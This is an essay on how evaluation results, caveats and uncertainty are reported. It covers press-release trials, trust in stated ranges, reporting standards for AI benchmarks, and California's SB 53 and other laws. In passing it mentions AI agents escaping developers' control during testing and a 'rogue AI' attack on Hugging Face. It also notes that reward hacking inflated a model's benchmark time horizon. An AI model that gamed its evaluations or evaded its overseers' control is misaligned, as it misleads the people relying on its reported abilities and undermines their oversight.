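| Claim | 64 | Wording that matched the evidence: "may increase" or "is linked to" for a correlational study, "increases" or "can increase" for an experiment |
| Caveat | 79 | A sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect |
| Both | 80 | Both changes |

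The press office could accept, edit or refuse the suggestion. Two researchers who did not know which group a release belonged to then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed.

Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, even where a press office ignored the advice, so a difference between them is good evidence that the advice caused it. The as-treated analysis compares releases by the wording journalists received. It is more sensitive, but press offices that write carefully may also differ in other ways.

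| Share of news stories | Intention to treat: change suggested / not suggested | As treated: release had the wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. That difference came from the group with both changes, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, against 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The comparison of 60% against 32% wasn't randomised, so it is a mistake to quote it as the result of a randomised trial.

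The two analyses differ so much because the suggestions hardly changed what the press offices sent out. Many drafts were already careful, perhaps because offices that join such a trial care about the problem. Over 30% of the drafts on observational studies contained an explicit caveat about cause, compared with under 10% in 2014 and 2015. Press offices also rejected about 40% of the suggested caveats and 13 of the 22 suggested headlines. In the caveat groups, 40% of the final releases contained a statement about cause, compared with 17% of the others. The corresponding figures were 91% and 82% for main claims that matched the evidence, and 76% and 70% for headlines that did.

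A rough check suggests that the two sets of results are compatible. If the whole as-treated difference were causal, the extra careful releases should have raised the share of careful news by about 5 percentage points for caveats, 2.5 for main claims and 2 for headlines. In the trial, the increases were 5, 2 and 4 points. The randomised results are about as large as we would expect if journalists follow the release, but they are too imprecise to prove that they do.

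The figure for caveats is the most convincing. Journalists almost never added a caveat when the press release had none, and differences between press offices are unlikely to explain that. But even when the release had a caveat, four in five stories left it out.

Adams and colleagues found no sign that careful claims reduce news coverage: 55% of press releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested changes to the claims. When they suggested adding caveats, 53% of releases made the news, compared with 56% when they didn't, so a small loss of coverage is possible. In the as-treated analysis, which grouped releases by whether they actually contained caveats, 66% of those with caveats made the news, compared with 52% of those without.

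### Whether press offices changed by themselves

The first study of university press releases appeared in December 2014 and got a lot of attention. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015. The share that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%).

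Bratton and colleagues point out that their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the research halved exaggeration. The rate may have been unusually high in 2014 and then drifted back, since a reanalysis of the 2011 releases, with a similar definition, had put the share at 19%. The comparison also covers only 98 releases. The word "following" in their title is accurate about the order of events, but many readers will take it to mean "because of".

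The 19% figure also depends heavily on the scale used. The original study, which used an earlier scale, found exaggerated causal claims in 33% of releases from the same year. On the later scale, only "causes" and "can cause" are too strong for a correlation, because readers did not consistently rank "might" above "linked to".

More accurate press releases can only partly reduce overstatement in the news, because journalists also overstate findings from careful releases. Bratton and colleagues calculated that a fall in overstatement from 28% to 13% in releases should reduce it from about 30% to 22% in news. The observed fall in news, from 30% to 20%, could be due to chance. An evaluator who corrects a misleading summary should likewise expect fewer misleading stories, but still some.

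### What stated uncertainty does to trust

An organisation may leave out a confidence interval for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested whether this fear is justified.

In the first experiment, some people read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across all four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55.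 The range made no measurable difference to trust in the people who produced the number.

On the BBC's site, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real story on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" recognised that the figure was less certain but did not trust it any less.

Those ranges were narrow, and AI evaluations often produce wide ones. But a wide range did not significantly reduce trust either in another experiment, where people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. That range is proportionally as wide as METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Writing the unemployment range as "±99,000" did significantly reduce trust, although this format caused no significant loss in a later experiment on migration.

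Words such as "estimated" and "around" had almost no effect on trust or on how uncertain people thought the number was. AP's statement that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" therefore probably conveyed less doubt than a careful reader would find in it. Replacing an interval with "about" keeps a sentence accurate, but most readers won't notice that the number is uncertain.

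In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same pattern for a COVID-19 statistic among 10,519 people in 12 countries. But averages can hide a minority who react badly. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies in which between 8% and 20% of participants saw ranges as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. All this research concerned public statistics and risks, and people may react differently when a company gives a range for its own product.

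### Reporting standards

A reporting standard lists what every account of a test should include, so that authors don't have to decide each time which conditions matter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the statistical uncertainty and how human experts performed. The report should also state what result would rule a danger in or out, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation. A developer that has to withhold a dangerous detail can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a poor test could get full marks if the developer described it completely.

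In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used this standard, which they had all helped to write, to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they considered, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and the remaining 7 were met by none. No report specified what evidence would show that its conclusions were wrong.

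Some of the omissions made a model look less dangerous. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a practical virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's maker later gave both models its recommended version, in which models must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Readers of OpenAI's report would have concluded that this skill had not improved.

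Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the other three. One human score came from a harder version of the test, which makes Gemini look better by comparison, but adding human scores still changes what a reader would think of the results.

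All three reports predate STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and don't measure the standard's effect. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with later reports. Medicine gives some reason for caution about the standard's likely effect, because guidelines for reporting clinical trials had existed for well over a decade when Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in 40% of trial abstracts.

People rarely fill in voluntary forms, so Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards that software completes as far as it can from published results, flagging what is missing. A plain-language version for non-specialists has a space for the test's main caveat. The live site, run by EvalEval, also keeps versions of its corrections, which would help readers check whether a quoted score has since changed.

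The cards show that developers document their results even less than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs where both had reported scores, outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and developers supplied none. In tests of AI agents, nobody recorded the limits on the run, although a larger budget can greatly change the result.

A second measurement is also useful, though few pairings have one. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, and people may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt the first result.

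Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people (ten, according to the abstract), whose comments on the cards were mostly favourable. The researchers have not yet tested whether the cards lead readers to more accurate conclusions. Yavchitz and colleagues' reading test would work well for this, with the card in place of the press release.

Standards for independence have even less evidence behind them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the circumstances of an audit as well as its findings. Adan and colleagues' conditions, such as freedom to choose methods and publish results, could serve as a checklist for those circumstances. Evaluation Cards label results as first-party or third-party but rely on what the reporting organisation declares, so the weapons-scanner test that Evolv helped to design could be labelled third-party.

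Governments are writing guidance too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose enough for readers to interpret a result and judge its limits. UK AISI has published recommended practices, which include making the main findings understandable to non-specialists without leaving out the technical detail. An interviewee in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* points out, however, that asking for standards will produce a lot of them, "but that doesn't mean they'll be adopted".

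### What the law forbids

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a legal duty to describe AI risks accurately. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of frontier models from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

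According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic" risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban doesn't cover ordinary boasts about capability, or anything a consultancy, an investor or a newspaper writes about someone else's model.

Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They don't have to publish the evaluators' conclusions in the evaluators' own words. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply to documents a developer publishes to comply with the law, so they probably don't cover a report METR publishes.

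The law leaves companies a lot of room, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" shows. The sentence concealed how close the company's estimate was to two but was consistent with it, so the company would have a strong good-faith defence.

A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban encourages companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't be completely silent, because the law requires the summaries. They can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts, where their staff might have spoken more frankly.

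The attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the bill summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

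California used other laws. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a demand for information in September, and the state sued in November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Department of Justice) cites unfair competition and public nuisance law. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still play a part. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring.

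A legal complaint is also a retelling, written by a party that wants to win. California's complaint against OpenAI states that the company has admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The introduction doesn't define losing control or give the number of tests, so readers can't tell whether the 80 cases resemble the Hugging Face attack or were mostly trivial. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) correctly describes the state as "accusing" the company, but later versions of the story may well omit that word.

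Other laws reach further than SB 53, because they aren't limited to catastrophic risk or, in some cases, to AI.

| Law | Duty | Who can enforce it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | No unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce | The FTC | Evolv and IntelliVision settlements |
| US securities fraud rules | No false statement of an important fact to investors, and no omission that makes a statement misleading | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prosecutors and, for some claims, investors | Two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 over claims about their use of AI |
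| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests | The European Commission | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

The FTC's authority is well suited to advertisements that quote an outside test, as both settlements show. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law.

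Securities rules come closest to punishing a missing caveat. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main antifraud rule covers half-truths but not pure silence. A company that tells investors its model scored 100% without saying that the set-up was specially adapted therefore takes a legal risk it could avoid by not mentioning the test. Anthropic used its most cautious wording about research speed, "may imminently meet", in a filing to investors. The caution may reflect the threat of lawsuits, but the company also had more evidence by then than in August.

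Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test models, but it doesn't require them to describe outside results fairly to the public. The requirement for independent evaluators comes mainly from a voluntary code of practice, which allows exceptions. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these laws changes how companies word their results.

### Caveats as a way to create doubt

More caveats aren't always better. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry fought the evidence against smoking by stressing what scientists did not yet know. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The companies did not have to prove cigarettes were safe as long as enough people thought the question was still open.

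Much of what the tobacco industry said was true. Many smokers never get lung cancer, and most of the evidence about people came from observational studies. Adams and colleagues suggested a caveat for such studies, that they don't allow a conclusion about cause, and it would have suited the industry. The researchers make an exception where the weight of evidence is unusually large, but a press officer who followed the rule mechanically would have kept writing that smoking "may" cause cancer long after scientists had established that it does.

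McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry to argue for fuller reporting, because the companies promoted flawed and selective research to make smoking look safe. They are right that an industry can hide the weaknesses in its own evidence, but it can also exaggerate the weaknesses in everyone else's.

An AI company that opposed regulation could do the same with the evaluations in earlier sections, by pointing out that the UK institute's simulated network had no defenders, or that METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's models were improving only 1.3 times as fast as before. Kerr and colleagues note that communicators already worry about sceptics and political opponents using stated uncertainty in this way.

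A caveat should give the direction and likely size of any error in the result. The right-hand column below shows three vague caveats rewritten using findings from METR and the UK institute.

| Vague | Specific |
|---|---|
| Some successes may reflect cheating | Without the successes that came from reward hacking, GPT-5.4's time horizon falls from about 13 hours to about 6 |
| The simulation had limitations | The network had no defenders, so Mythos would probably do worse against a well-guarded company, but nobody has measured how much worse |
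| The budget was limited | Mythos was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money would probably do better |

Only the first of these gives the size of the effect, because the other sizes are unknown. But stating just the direction still prevents one kind of misuse, since nobody can then cite the limited budget as a reason to think Mythos is less dangerous than it looked.

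Van der Bles and colleagues found that vague statements damaged trust far more than ranges did, which supports this approach. They did not test what happens when an opponent exploits the range. Someone could play down METR's finding about Anthropic by quoting 1.1, the lowest of its alternative estimates, or cause alarm by quoting 2.9. If the full range is in print, readers can at least see that the quoted figure comes from one end of it.

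People who cast doubt on a result should meet the same requirement. Tobacco companies talked as if uncertainty could only mean that cigarettes were safer than the studies suggested, when they could also have been more dangerous.
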